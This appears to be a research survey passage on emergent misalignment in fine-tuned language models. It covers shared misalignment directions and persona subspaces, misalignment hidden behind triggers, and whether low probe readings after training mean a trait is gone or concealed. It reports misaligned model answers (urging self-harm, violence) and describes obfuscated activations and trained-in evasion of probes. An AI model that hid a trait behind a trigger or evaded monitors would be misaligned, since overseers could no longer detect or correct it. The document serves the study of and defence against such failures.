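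Sweeps also make false positives more likely. With 32 independent layers and a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 81%. Neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real figure is lower, but researchers should still choose the layer on one set of examples and report the result on another. To compare a model before and after identity training, they need to sweep both versions. If a malice reading falls at layer 16 but rises at layer 24, the training may have changed where the model computes the trait without weakening it.

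## Do shared directions in misaligned models show a single misaligned trait?

To test the integration claim, researchers need models in which several misaligned traits appeared together for a known reason, so they can check whether similar directions point to one cause. Emergent misalignment provides such models. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the model's answers to questions unrelated to programming, in which it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for eradicating humanity. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

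Others have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. They usually train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the original weights unchanged. An answer typically counts as misaligned if a judge model gives it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions, so rates from different experiments can't be compared directly. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

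Experiments on these models can show that misaligned traits sometimes share a cause, but not that identity training merges traits, because the training they use pushes a model towards harm instead of giving it a stable character.

### One direction that works in several models

The case for a common cause comes largely from 2025 experiments by Soligo and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice until 18.8% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation over aligned answers from the mean over misaligned ones. Nobody had told the model to misbehave, so this direction should not reflect obedience to an evil instruction, as the usual trait directions might. When they added it to the original model at a middle layer, up to half of the answers became misaligned.

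Removing such a direction also reduced misalignment when the direction came from a different model. Soligo and colleagues took one from a second medical model, which had only nine very small adapters, and removed it from a model trained on extreme-sports advice. The sports model's misalignment rate fell from 20.2% to 4.5%. The two models had different training data and very different numbers of adapters, so the direction evidently captures something that isn't specific to medicine.

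Another of their experiments complicates this. They trained an adapter that could only add one fixed vector to the residual stream, with a strength that varied by token. This also made the model misaligned, but the learned vector was nearly orthogonal to the mean-difference direction at the same layer, with a cosine of just 0.04. However, the changes the two vectors caused in later layers had a cosine of 0.42, well above the figure for random vectors. Removing the mean-difference direction from the learned vector also cut misalignment by 30%, even though removing such a small component shortens the vector by less than 0.1%.

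Anyone who claimed separation based on the 0.04 would therefore have missed a real connection. But a cosine of 0.42 is far from 1, and the vectors may work partly through different mechanisms. Soligo and colleagues found a similar mixture within a single medical model. Of its nine adapters, two seemed to specialise in medical misalignment, while six carried information about misalignment in general.

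Similar directions could still depend on different parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts responsible in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23 towards the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in all three models. This overlap is very unlikely to be chance. Even if only the 96 heads in layers 17 to 22 could have ranked highly, three random sets of five would have a head in common only about 1% of the time.

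Replacing each model's top five heads with the original model's versions reduced misalignment:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another, this restored 59% to 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. These results come from only nine test questions. All the example answers used to find the directions came from the medical model, which could make the three directions look more alike than they are. The medical model kept more than half of its misalignment after the replacement, so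 the selected heads are only part of the mechanism.

### Features that drive misalignment and features that hold it back

A single direction can combine several causes that usually occur together. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them with sparse autoencoders in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They compared which features were active before and after fine-tuning, and found several "misaligned persona" features. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misbehaviour most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would become misaligned. Emergent misalignment also appeared in models without safety training, so it can't only be the loss of that training.

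Researchers at OpenAI then examined the features that had become less active. In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), they steered misaligned models with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had decreased most. Several made the models behave well again. The most effective was an "assistant persona" feature, which is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Increasing its activity brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, and fewer than 1% of answers were incoherent. Many of the other effective features related to answering questions or giving advice.

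In the original model, turning up a misaligned persona feature caused misalignment, but turning down the best assistant features often had little effect. OpenAI therefore describes the persona features as actively causing misalignment and the assistant features as protecting against it. The effect might also be small because several protective features can substitute for one another, in which case turning down one at a time would not show how much they matter. Either way, a misaligned model differs from the original in more than one feature.

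This matters for identity training because strengthening a protective feature, such as the assistant feature, could weaken malice, deceit and recklessness together even if they have separate causes. Readings of all three would then fall together, as a simple version of the integration hypothesis also predicts. Their directions could also look alike because each partly reflects the loss of the assistant feature. To test whether the traits share a cause or only a protection, a researcher could hold the assistant feature at its normal level and check whether removing the malice direction still reduces deceit.

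### A persona subspace that exists before the bad training

The directions discussed so far come from models that were already misaligned, so they might reflect a result of the training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for a shared cause in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model wrote an answer under a neutral prompt. It then processed that answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of them as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical both times, any difference in activations over its words had to come from the description.

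Nadaf did this in four domains, including code and sports, and kept the four main axes of difference in each. The persona subspaces from different domains had an average overlap of 0.513, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more between domains, at 0.801, probably because formal writing looks much the same whatever the topic. So a high overlap between domains doesn't by itself indicate a persona. However, the part of the persona subspaces shared by all domains had an overlap of only 0.182 with the shared part for style and 0.097 with the shared part for topic, so most of what the persona subspaces share is neither style nor topic. It could still include the wording of the persona descriptions, if these used similar terms in every domain.

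Nadaf then intervened on this subspace, using a random subspace or vector as a control where the table gives one:

| Intervention | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout harmful fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Remove it only while the finished misaligned model writes | Misalignment fell by 36% | No reduction |
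| Add it to the original model at increasing strengths | Misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 45.4% | No misalignment |
| Stop the weights from being updated along it | 26.6% misaligned | 26.7% with ordinary fine-tuning |

The first and third rows are unusually good evidence that the subspace helps cause misalignment, because Nadaf fixed the subspace before the harmful training and at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent at the strengths in the third row. Misalignment was still 0.0% when Nadaf left the Assistant Axis in place and removed only the rest of the subspace. This test matters because the subspace overlaps with that axis, with an average cosine of 0.565, so removing the whole subspace might have worked by changing the assistant.

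The second row suggests that the subspace matters more for acquiring misalignment than for expressing it. Removing the subspace after the model had learned to misbehave left about two thirds of the misbehaviour in place. The trained model may have other routes to the same behaviour, or the intervention may have been weaker at that stage. Nadaf also edited the weights of a misaligned model to stop them from writing to the subspace. Adding the subspace's direction to the edited model brought misalignment back at the same strength as before the edit. When the direction was extracted again after the edit, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

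These results don't establish a single misaligned trait. When Nadaf removed the subspace during training, the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for learning that advice fell from 0.902 to 0. The intervention may have removed a reckless disposition, or the ability to represent any bad character. The control subspace had the same number of dimensions but did not necessarily carry as much of the model's activity, so removing it may have been less disruptive. The results also come from only one model and one fine-tuning method.

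Nadaf favours the explanation that harmful training examples act as evidence about who is speaking. An adviser who is reckless about medicine is probably reckless about money too, so the model changes its default speaker in every context. If so, insecure code should push the model towards misalignment more than the same code in a security course does. At the first step of training, it did so in 69% of groups of test questions, but the difference was only about 7% as large as the effect the two datasets shared. Training on ordinary chat pushed the model in the same direction slightly more than insecure code did. After training, the models trained on insecure code were misaligned 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the security course 4.5 to 8.0%, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The results show a sign of inference about the speaker, but also a larger, unexplained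 effect of fine-tuning in general.

In related experiments cited by Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt transplanted a persona direction into a model that shared only its initial training with the source model. Misaligned answers rose to 2.83%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. This small effect suggests that a direction can influence a model's answers even if the model never learned to express it during harmful fine-tuning.

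They also found that the direction's role depends on how the model is trained. Training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA made it misaligned 3.4% of the time and moved it towards the persona direction. Updating all the weights on the same data made it misaligned only 0.3% of the time and moved it away from that direction. In another experiment, steering the model away from the direction during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 50%, while steering with random directions did not. Training may have compensated for the steering, so pushing against a trait direction is different from removing it and can increase misalignment. Much of the evidence for convergence comes from LoRA, so the common direction may partly reflect which solutions a small adapter can find easily.

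### When directions do not transfer

Bad medical, financial and sports advice have similar formats as well as similar faults. Li, Dai and colleagues tested whether the common direction survives a change of format in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that return the same advice, and insecure code as advice about programming. They also changed the format of a third dataset that makes models misaligned, which contains unpopular aesthetic preferences such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

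| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine between misalignment directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
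| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The cosines could be low even if the directions reflect a single trait. Changing the format also made training less effective, cutting misalignment by 52.5% on average, so the misaligned answers were probably rarer and the directions noisier. Differences in the kind of text can also lower the cosine between two directions for the same trait, as they did for evil in stories and dialogue.

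The ablation result is harder to explain by noise in the direction. Li and colleagues tested an Olmo model trained on medical advice, which was misaligned 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.28%. Noise might have made the ablation ineffective, but it would not obviously have more than tripled the rate. The insecure-code direction may have contained something that was suppressing the medical model's misalignment, such as an assistant feature. Repeating the test with many random directions would show how unusual the increase is. Whatever its cause, the transfer of directions that Soligo and colleagues found between medical and sports models does not extend to every misaligned model.

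Li and colleagues also found that misalignment spreads more strongly to some questions than to others. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 questions was from the average of the harmful training data. After training, models tended to give more evil answers to closer questions, and the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73. They averaged the questions in groups of up to 20, so the correlation for single questions is probably weaker. When they instead told models to be evil, the correlation averaged −0.08. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona.

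That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. The correlations average −0.08 but range from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another, so evil prompts have no consistent pattern to compare with. A model could also learn a single malicious persona that appears more often on questions similar to its training data. But the result counts against a version of integration in which one misaligned cause is equally active everywhere.

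In an early draft posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2025, Hunter argues that misalignment has several independent causes. The draft compares steering vectors from six misaligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and finds three groups: two medical models, a financial and a sports model, and two models trained on profanity or malicious answers. The average vectors of the medical and profanity groups were 100.2° apart (a cosine of about −0.18). This is weaker evidence than the work above because it rests on six vectors, and Hunter trained both models in the profanity group, so the angle may partly reflect differences in training methods. The draft also contradicts itself by reporting a dominant shared component and later concluding that there isn't one. Hunter's vectors were also 57 to 64% effective in the other laboratory's models, which fits poorly with independent mechanisms.

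Behaviour shows in more detail what the models share. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They excluded questions about the training topic. To compare behaviours with different starting rates, they divided each increase by the largest increase possible. A rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5, the same as a rise from 0% to 50%.

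If a single trait of varying strength were responsible, two models with the same overall misalignment rate should misbehave in similar ways. The overall rate on the usual eight questions explained about 60% of the variation in the models' detailed behaviour profiles. But among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical overall rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The overall rate explained 79% of the variation in hostility towards humans but only 28% of the variation in deception. Some of these differences may come from the original models, which already behaved differently before fine-tuning. The results fit one shared influence plus several more specific ones better than they fit either a single trait or fully independent traits.

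The common influence may also be less general than the early experiments suggested. The newest models in the study changed least, with average increases of 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, though Domingues and colleagues suggest their adapter may have had little effect on Qwen3.8's unusual architecture. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that features of the datasets and the evaluation may account for part of the reported effect. Models at first seemed to recover almost immediately after training on a few good examples. Once the researchers corrected for a superficial difference in the data, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. The similarity between successive adapters did not reliably change when the behaviour did.

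### A shared route, a shared character or a shared goal

The evidence best supports a shared mechanism for producing misaligned output, at least among models with the same origin and similar training data. Directions and attention heads from one model affect misalignment in another, and nearly perpendicular vectors can have similar effects in later layers. But this doesn't show that the misalignment has the same cause in each model. A model that is careless about medicine and one that wants to hurt its users could both rely on the same heads to produce bad advice.

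There is also reasonable evidence that a representation of the speaker is involved. Nadaf's subspace came from descriptions of a speaker, and Wang and colleagues' strongest feature represents a toxic persona. This would explain why the effects of narrow training spread to traits that people tend to have together. But the misaligned models don't necessarily all have the same character. Weckauff and colleagues found that the harmful-behaviour direction of their medical model had cosines of 0.70 to 0.72 with the directions of their legal and security models. Yet the medical model described itself as misaligned, while the other two described themselves as aligned.

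The models also differed in which answers they recognised as their own. When Weckauff and colleagues offered a harmless alternative, the financial model recognised its own harmful answers 99% of the time. The insecure-code model did so only 14% of the time, though it recognised 97% of its harmless answers. This difference doesn't rule out a shared character, because a deceitful character might disown its harmful answers. But a similar harm direction is not enough to show that two models have the same picture of themselves.

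The fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep characters apart. Costa and Vicente propose this explanation in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* and test it by having models answer a moral questionnaire in different roles. Harmful traits could then appear together because the model no longer maintains a consistent assistant, even if no single malicious character has replaced it. A researcher could distinguish this loss of consistency from a malicious character by checking whether unrelated harmless traits, such as shyness and boastfulness, also start to appear in the wrong roles.

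None of these experiments shows a shared goal. A model with a goal would change its behaviour to suit the situation while working towards the same end. A test for a shared harmful goal would therefore need tasks in which the goal calls for opposite actions, such as telling the truth in one and lying in the other, as in the earlier example of secret loyalty to a company. Researchers studying emergent misalignment mostly count harmful answers to separate questions, which a persona or a bad habit could also produce.

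The inconsistency of these models' answers gives some reason to doubt that they are pursuing a goal. Weckauff and colleagues found that every model gave harmful answers to more questions when they sampled ten answers per question instead of one, so the same question could get a harmful answer on one attempt and a harmless one on the next. A model with the goal of causing harm undetected would have little reason to recommend violence openly on some attempts, though it might pursue that goal unreliably. The direct evidence is for a tendency to give harmful answers some of the time, and inferring a hidden drive would require further evidence that the models plan towards an end.

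### What is known about identity training

No published study appears to have compared the directions for several misaligned traits before and after identity training, so there is no direct measurement of whether this training merges the traits, separates them or leaves their relations unchanged. In the closest work, Sturgeon and colleagues found that Open Character Training moved the truth direction, but that result involves only one direction and no misaligned trait.

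Some experiments connect identity with emergent misalignment. Tagade and colleagues found that almost all their harmful fine-tuning reduced a model's ability to recognise its own writing to about chance. *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment*, a post about the same line of work, reports that removing the system prompt "You are Qwen..." from the harmful training data largely prevented Qwen2.5 32B from becoming misaligned. It also reports that training which confused the model about its identity made misalignment worse. The model may attach what it learns to the character named in the prompt, or the prompt may just be a familiar context in which the model repeats what it learned, as any other fixed text might be. Training with an equally common prompt that doesn't mention identity would help separate these explanations.

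Character training can change traits that it does not target. *Side Effects of Character Training* compares versions of Qwen2.5 7B trained on 11 characters, using a rating system in which models judge one another's answers. Training the model to be sarcastic raised its misalignment rating by 140 points, more than the 115 points from training it to be misaligned. Training it to be misaligned also raised its sarcasm rating, by 52 points. Prompting the model to be sarcastic, without training it, did not raise its misalignment in the same way. Training may have linked the two traits inside the model, or the judges may have seen contempt in the trained model's sarcasm and counted it as misalignment. Some of the judges were misaligned models, and the researchers doubt whether such models are reliable.

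Ordinary assistant training offers a partial comparison. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that OLMo-3 became less impolite when it was trained to imitate example answers, but evil and sycophancy dropped only later, during preference learning. This shared timing is weak evidence of a common cause, because the preference data may have penalised each trait separately. The same problem would arise with Open Character Training, which also uses preference learning.

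In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues mapped personality traits, including evil and sycophancy, in aligned models and in versions corrupted by fine-tuning. The relations between the traits were highly stable. If this also holds for identity training, the similarity between malice and deceit after training may have been there before it. But stability wouldn't show that training had no effect, because training can lead a model to use an existing connection between traits without changing the angles between their directions.

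Researchers could run the missing comparison on the character-trained models from *Side Effects of Character Training* and the original Qwen model, all of which are public. They could extract directions for malice, deceit, sycophancy and a dozen harmless traits from each model. Training another version for as long on text unrelated to character would show how much fine-tuning alone moves the directions. Because the original Qwen model is already fairly well behaved, the best test would start from a version with several known misaligned traits and train the same identities into it.

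If identity training merges the misaligned traits, they should become more similar to one another than the harmless traits do. Removing the malice direction should also weaken deceit more after the training than before it. If deceit weakens just as much before the training, then the training did not create the common cause of malice and deceit.

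## What does a low reading mean after training?

A trait reading may fall during training for at least four reasons. The trait may be gone. The model may now encode it differently, so that the old direction no longer measures it. The trait may now appear only under a trigger, such as a topic or format that was missing when researchers took the reading. Or the model may still behave badly, but training that favoured low readings has produced obfuscated activations, which are internal states that carry the trait without registering on the reading.

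The old reading is low in all four cases, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart. They can test the model in the context where it originally learned the trait, refit a probe on newly labelled examples, or retrain the model on examples of the trait and see how quickly the trait comes back.

| Explanation | Behaviour in the original training context | Probe refitted on fresh labels | Return of the trait with retraining |
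|---|---|---|---|
| Gone | Good | Finds no sign of the trait in the model's own conduct | As slow as in a similar model that never had it |
| Encoding moved | Still bad | Detects the trait along a new direction | Little or nothing to relearn |
| Triggered | Bad when the trigger is present | Detects the trait if the examples contain the trigger | Fast, especially if the examples contain the trigger |
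| Concealed | Still bad | Detects the trait, unless the concealment also works on new probes | Little or nothing to relearn |

Researchers would expect almost the same results whether a trait's direction has moved or the trait is concealed, so they would also have to look at how the training worked. Ordinary training doesn't target malice in particular, so if it moved the malice direction, it should also have moved the directions for harmless traits such as pedantry. If only the malice reading has stopped working, and the training rewarded low malice readings, concealment is more likely.

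A refitted probe is easy to misinterpret because a model can recognise malicious text without being malicious. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training made two models considerably less harmful, but new linear probes still separated harmful from harmless prewritten answers with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. A refitted probe can show that the trait remains only if its labels describe what the model itself did.

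### Has the encoding moved?

How far a direction moves depends on the training. *Capsule Lens* (2026) compares directions for everyday concepts, such as "breakfast" and "police", before and after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. At one late layer, the new directions had cosines of about 0.97 to 0.98 with the old ones. If the malice direction moved that little, the old direction would still capture about 97% of the malice, so the movement couldn't explain a large fall in the reading.

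Character training may move directions much further. The truth probes that Sturgeon and colleagues refitted after such training had an average cosine of 0.40 with the original probe. If a malice direction moved that far, a reading along the original direction would fall by 60% even if the trait stayed the same. The actual shift may be smaller, because a probe's weights can change more than the encoding it measures.

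Researchers can correct for movement without new examples of the trait. They run the same text through the model before and after training, then fit an affine map (a linear transformation plus a constant shift) from the new activations to the old ones, so that the old probe works on the new model. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), this restored the probe's performance in all nine cases, while a rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss. The method is especially useful when a model refuses to write malicious examples. But because the map is fitted to reproduce the old activations, it may also restore a malice reading from the content of a text, even if the new model no longer acts on it.

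### Suppression comes before forgetting

A model can stop showing a behaviour long before it loses the representations behind it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar with several interchangeable rules for each symbol, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of the rules. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules. But for orders of magnitude more training steps, replacing a permitted rule in the input with a deleted one barely changed the activations. The models could still interpret the deleted rules and predict what came next.

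The two changes seem to have different causes. Suppression comes from updates that keep pushing the weights the same way, so after *t* steps at learning rate η, which sets the size of each update, the weights have moved a distance proportional to ηt. The representations erode through random variation between batches of training data. Random steps partly cancel, so this distance grows only as η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore

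$$t_{\text{suppress}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{forget}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^{2}}.$$

Cutting the learning rate to a third makes suppression take three times as long and forgetting nine times as long. Measurements at three learning rates fit this pattern. A short training run at a low learning rate could therefore remove a behaviour while leaving nearly everything that produced it in place.

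Luo and colleagues saw the same order of events in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after about step 100. If they reintroduced French before that point, the model recovered it immediately, but later it relearned French much less readily. Writing French is a capability, not a character trait, and in larger coding models they found a similar separation between output and representations only in some cases.

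In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) made models misaligned, trained them on harmless data until their scores were close to the starting level, and then trained them on misaligned data again. The longer the first exposure had lasted, the faster the misalignment came back, even though the scores matched at the start of the second exposure. The same thing happened with safety training and with positive or negative film reviews, so it is probably a general feature of fine-tuning.

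A fast return of the trait therefore suggests that some trace of it remained after training, but not that the model is still malicious. Well-behaved models can also learn misconduct quickly, so the test needs a control model that received the same identity training but never had the trait. The retraining data also need to match in superficial ways such as length, which largely explained the apparently instant recovery in *An Emergent Mirage*.

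### Misalignment behind a trigger

A reading sometimes falls as behaviour improves. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned model on correct data, the features that contributed most to its misalignment became less active. Its main misalignment score recovered within 35 steps, though some other measures took much longer. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) pairs 12 kinds of harmful training data with 12 kinds of corrective data. Most of the corrective data left little misalignment on general questions, whether or not it resembled the harmful data.

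However, general questions may not contain the trigger. *Conditional misalignment*, from a group led by Owain Evans of the research organisation Truthful AI, tests common remedies with both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the harmful training data.

| Model and remedy | Misaligned answers to ordinary prompts | Cue added to the prompt | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
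| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes mixed with harmless recipes | 0% | The sea, seafood or fishing | 1.4 to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with helpful chat | Below 0.4% | Instruction to answer as a Python string | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 helpful chats | Near 0% | Instruction to answer as a Python string | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | An educational purpose | 7.1% |

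The misbehaviour extended beyond recipes and code. Evans recalled in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that the model trained on recipes gave sensible advice about making money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry. The remedies still helped. After 10,000 helpful chats, misalignment under the coding cue was far below the 22.3% in the mixed model, though about ten times as common as without the cue.

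Triggers can also be hard to guess. Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so that training is less likely to change the model's character. One experiment added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to data that otherwise made GPT-4.1 identify as Adolf Hitler. Without a system prompt, the trained models almost never claimed to be Hitler, but some did when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A researcher looking for triggers would be unlikely to try an instruction that forbids the behaviour.

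These results concern behaviour, but *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports readings. The researchers fine-tuned models on 500 malicious answers to prompts that began with a trigger, such as a rare word, and 500 harmless answers to the same prompts without it. In Qwen2.5-14B, both the reading along an "evil" direction and the evil behaviour stayed near their baselines without the trigger and rose sharply with it. In a related test, the model refused 97% of malicious requests without the trigger, so asking directly for harmful help would not have revealed the problem either.

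The direction worked well in this experiment, since it registered the trait whenever the model showed it. But a reading of the model's current state does not measure everything the model has learned. Su and colleagues installed the trigger on purpose, so their result does not show how often identity training leaves one behind. Triggers that developers did not install may be hard to find. Evans told Qureshi that he was less optimistic about discovering an inactive trigger, even with newer tools that describe a model's activations in ordinary language.

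### How much should a low reading change our minds?

Suppose that before taking a reading, a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that the trait remains. Suppose also that 90% of models without the trait have a low reading. These numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 such models, 800 would lack the trait, and 720 of those would have a low reading. The meaning of a low reading then depends on how many of the other 200 also read low:

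| Chance that a remaining trait reads low | Low readings with the trait | Low readings without it | Chance that the trait remains after a low reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 720 | 20/740, about 3% |
| 80% | 160 | 720 | 160/880, about 18% |
| 100% | 200 | 720 | 200/920, about 22% |

In the first row, the low reading is strong evidence that the trait is gone. In the second, it hardly changes the original 20% probability. The last row would apply to a trait that always reads low without its trigger. A low reading then makes the trait slightly more likely, because some models without the trait read high by accident.

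Researchers can't measure the chance in the first column on the model they are auditing, because they don't know whether it still has the trait. They could estimate it by putting model organisms through the same training, keeping those that demonstrably still have the trait, and counting how many give a low reading. The estimate would be most useful if some of the organisms had triggers that the people taking the readings didn't know about.

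More readings of the same kind add little if the trigger is missing from all the prompts, but a different test can add much more. Suppose the researcher in the second row also tries prompts that resemble the original source of the trait. If 95% of models without the trait behave well on these prompts, but only 30% of models with it do, then 684 of the 720 models without the trait pass, as do 48 of the 160 with it. The chance that the trait remains falls from 18% to about 7%. This assumes that the two tests fail independently, but both could easily miss a trait with an unknown trigger.

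### Training on the reading

If developers train a model only on its outputs, the training doesn't reward a low malice reading. The reading may still mislead for the reasons above, but it is partly independent of the training. If they train on the reading itself, they reward the model for a low value, which may then appear whether or not the trait is gone. In the example, this could move a researcher from the first row of the table to the last.

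A low reading after training can be misleading, because researchers have trained models so that linear probes no longer detect a behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that training on a fixed probe lowered its reading to the target, but the models stayed harmful. When the researchers kept updating the probes, harmful answers became much rarer, and Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75.

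The models trained to be harmless still rarely refused harmful requests. They often wrote garbled text or answered a different question, and one treated a request for bomb-making instructions as a request for a recipe. They had become safer, but the low harmfulness reading did not mean that they now objected to causing harm.

In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), suppressing selected internal features limited misalignment for one pass through the training data, but misalignment returned with longer training. This is somewhat like the persona direction re-forming after Nadaf's weight edits.

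Some people therefore argue that developers should never train on internal readings, a practice Zvi Mowshowitz called "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. They want to keep the internals as a final check. A developer who trains only on outputs can still examine the internals for signs that the good behaviour is superficial. A developer who also trains on the internals may have no independent evidence left to examine.

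Defenders answer that all alignment training relies on some imperfect measure, and that a model's internals may show things its outputs can't, such as whether it behaved well for the right reason. Goodfire, a company with a commercial interest in the question, argues that developers can use interpretability to see what a model would learn from its data and then change it. *Features as Rewards* (2026) applies probes in this way to reduce hallucination. It computes the reward from the original model's features, so the new model should not earn reward just by changing how it encodes a claim. The new model might still learn to word false claims in ways that the probes score as true.

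Much of this dispute is about whether measures kept out of training stay reliable. Newly fitted probes could still read harmfulness and dishonesty easily, which favours the defenders. But this mostly shows that the models could still recognise the two concepts, and stronger training might have a different effect. A probe kept out of training is also little help if it misses the same things as the one used in training. Even if training on internals makes models safer, a low score on the measure used in training would still be poor evidence that the trait is gone.

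### Does identity training create this pressure?

Open Character Training, the published form of identity training, uses only text, so it can affect a malice reading only indirectly, through the self-descriptions it trains. *Conditional misalignment* says that steering with an "evil" direction during training is not common in production, but outsiders can't check this for most companies.

A low reading is ambiguous after preventative steering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers using this method add a trait direction to the activations during fine-tuning, so that the model does not need to shift in that direction itself to fit the data. Once they stop adding it, the reading along that direction should be lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. The model may have avoided the trait, or it may have learned the same behaviour in a way the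 direction doesn't capture. The same reading can't distinguish these possibilities, so a test would have to use the model's behaviour or a direction derived from a different contrast set.

Developers can also create pressure by choosing between models. Suppose a team trains ten versions of an identity and releases the one with the lowest malice reading. If the trait remains in all ten, and each has an independent 10% chance of reading low, the chance of at least one low reading is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the trait is gone from all ten, a low reading is almost certain. If the chance that the trait remains starts at the same 20%, a low reading from the chosen version reduces it to about 14%, compared with 3% if the team had trained only one version. The team therefore needs to report how many versions it compared and test the chosen one with a measure it didn't use to make the choice.
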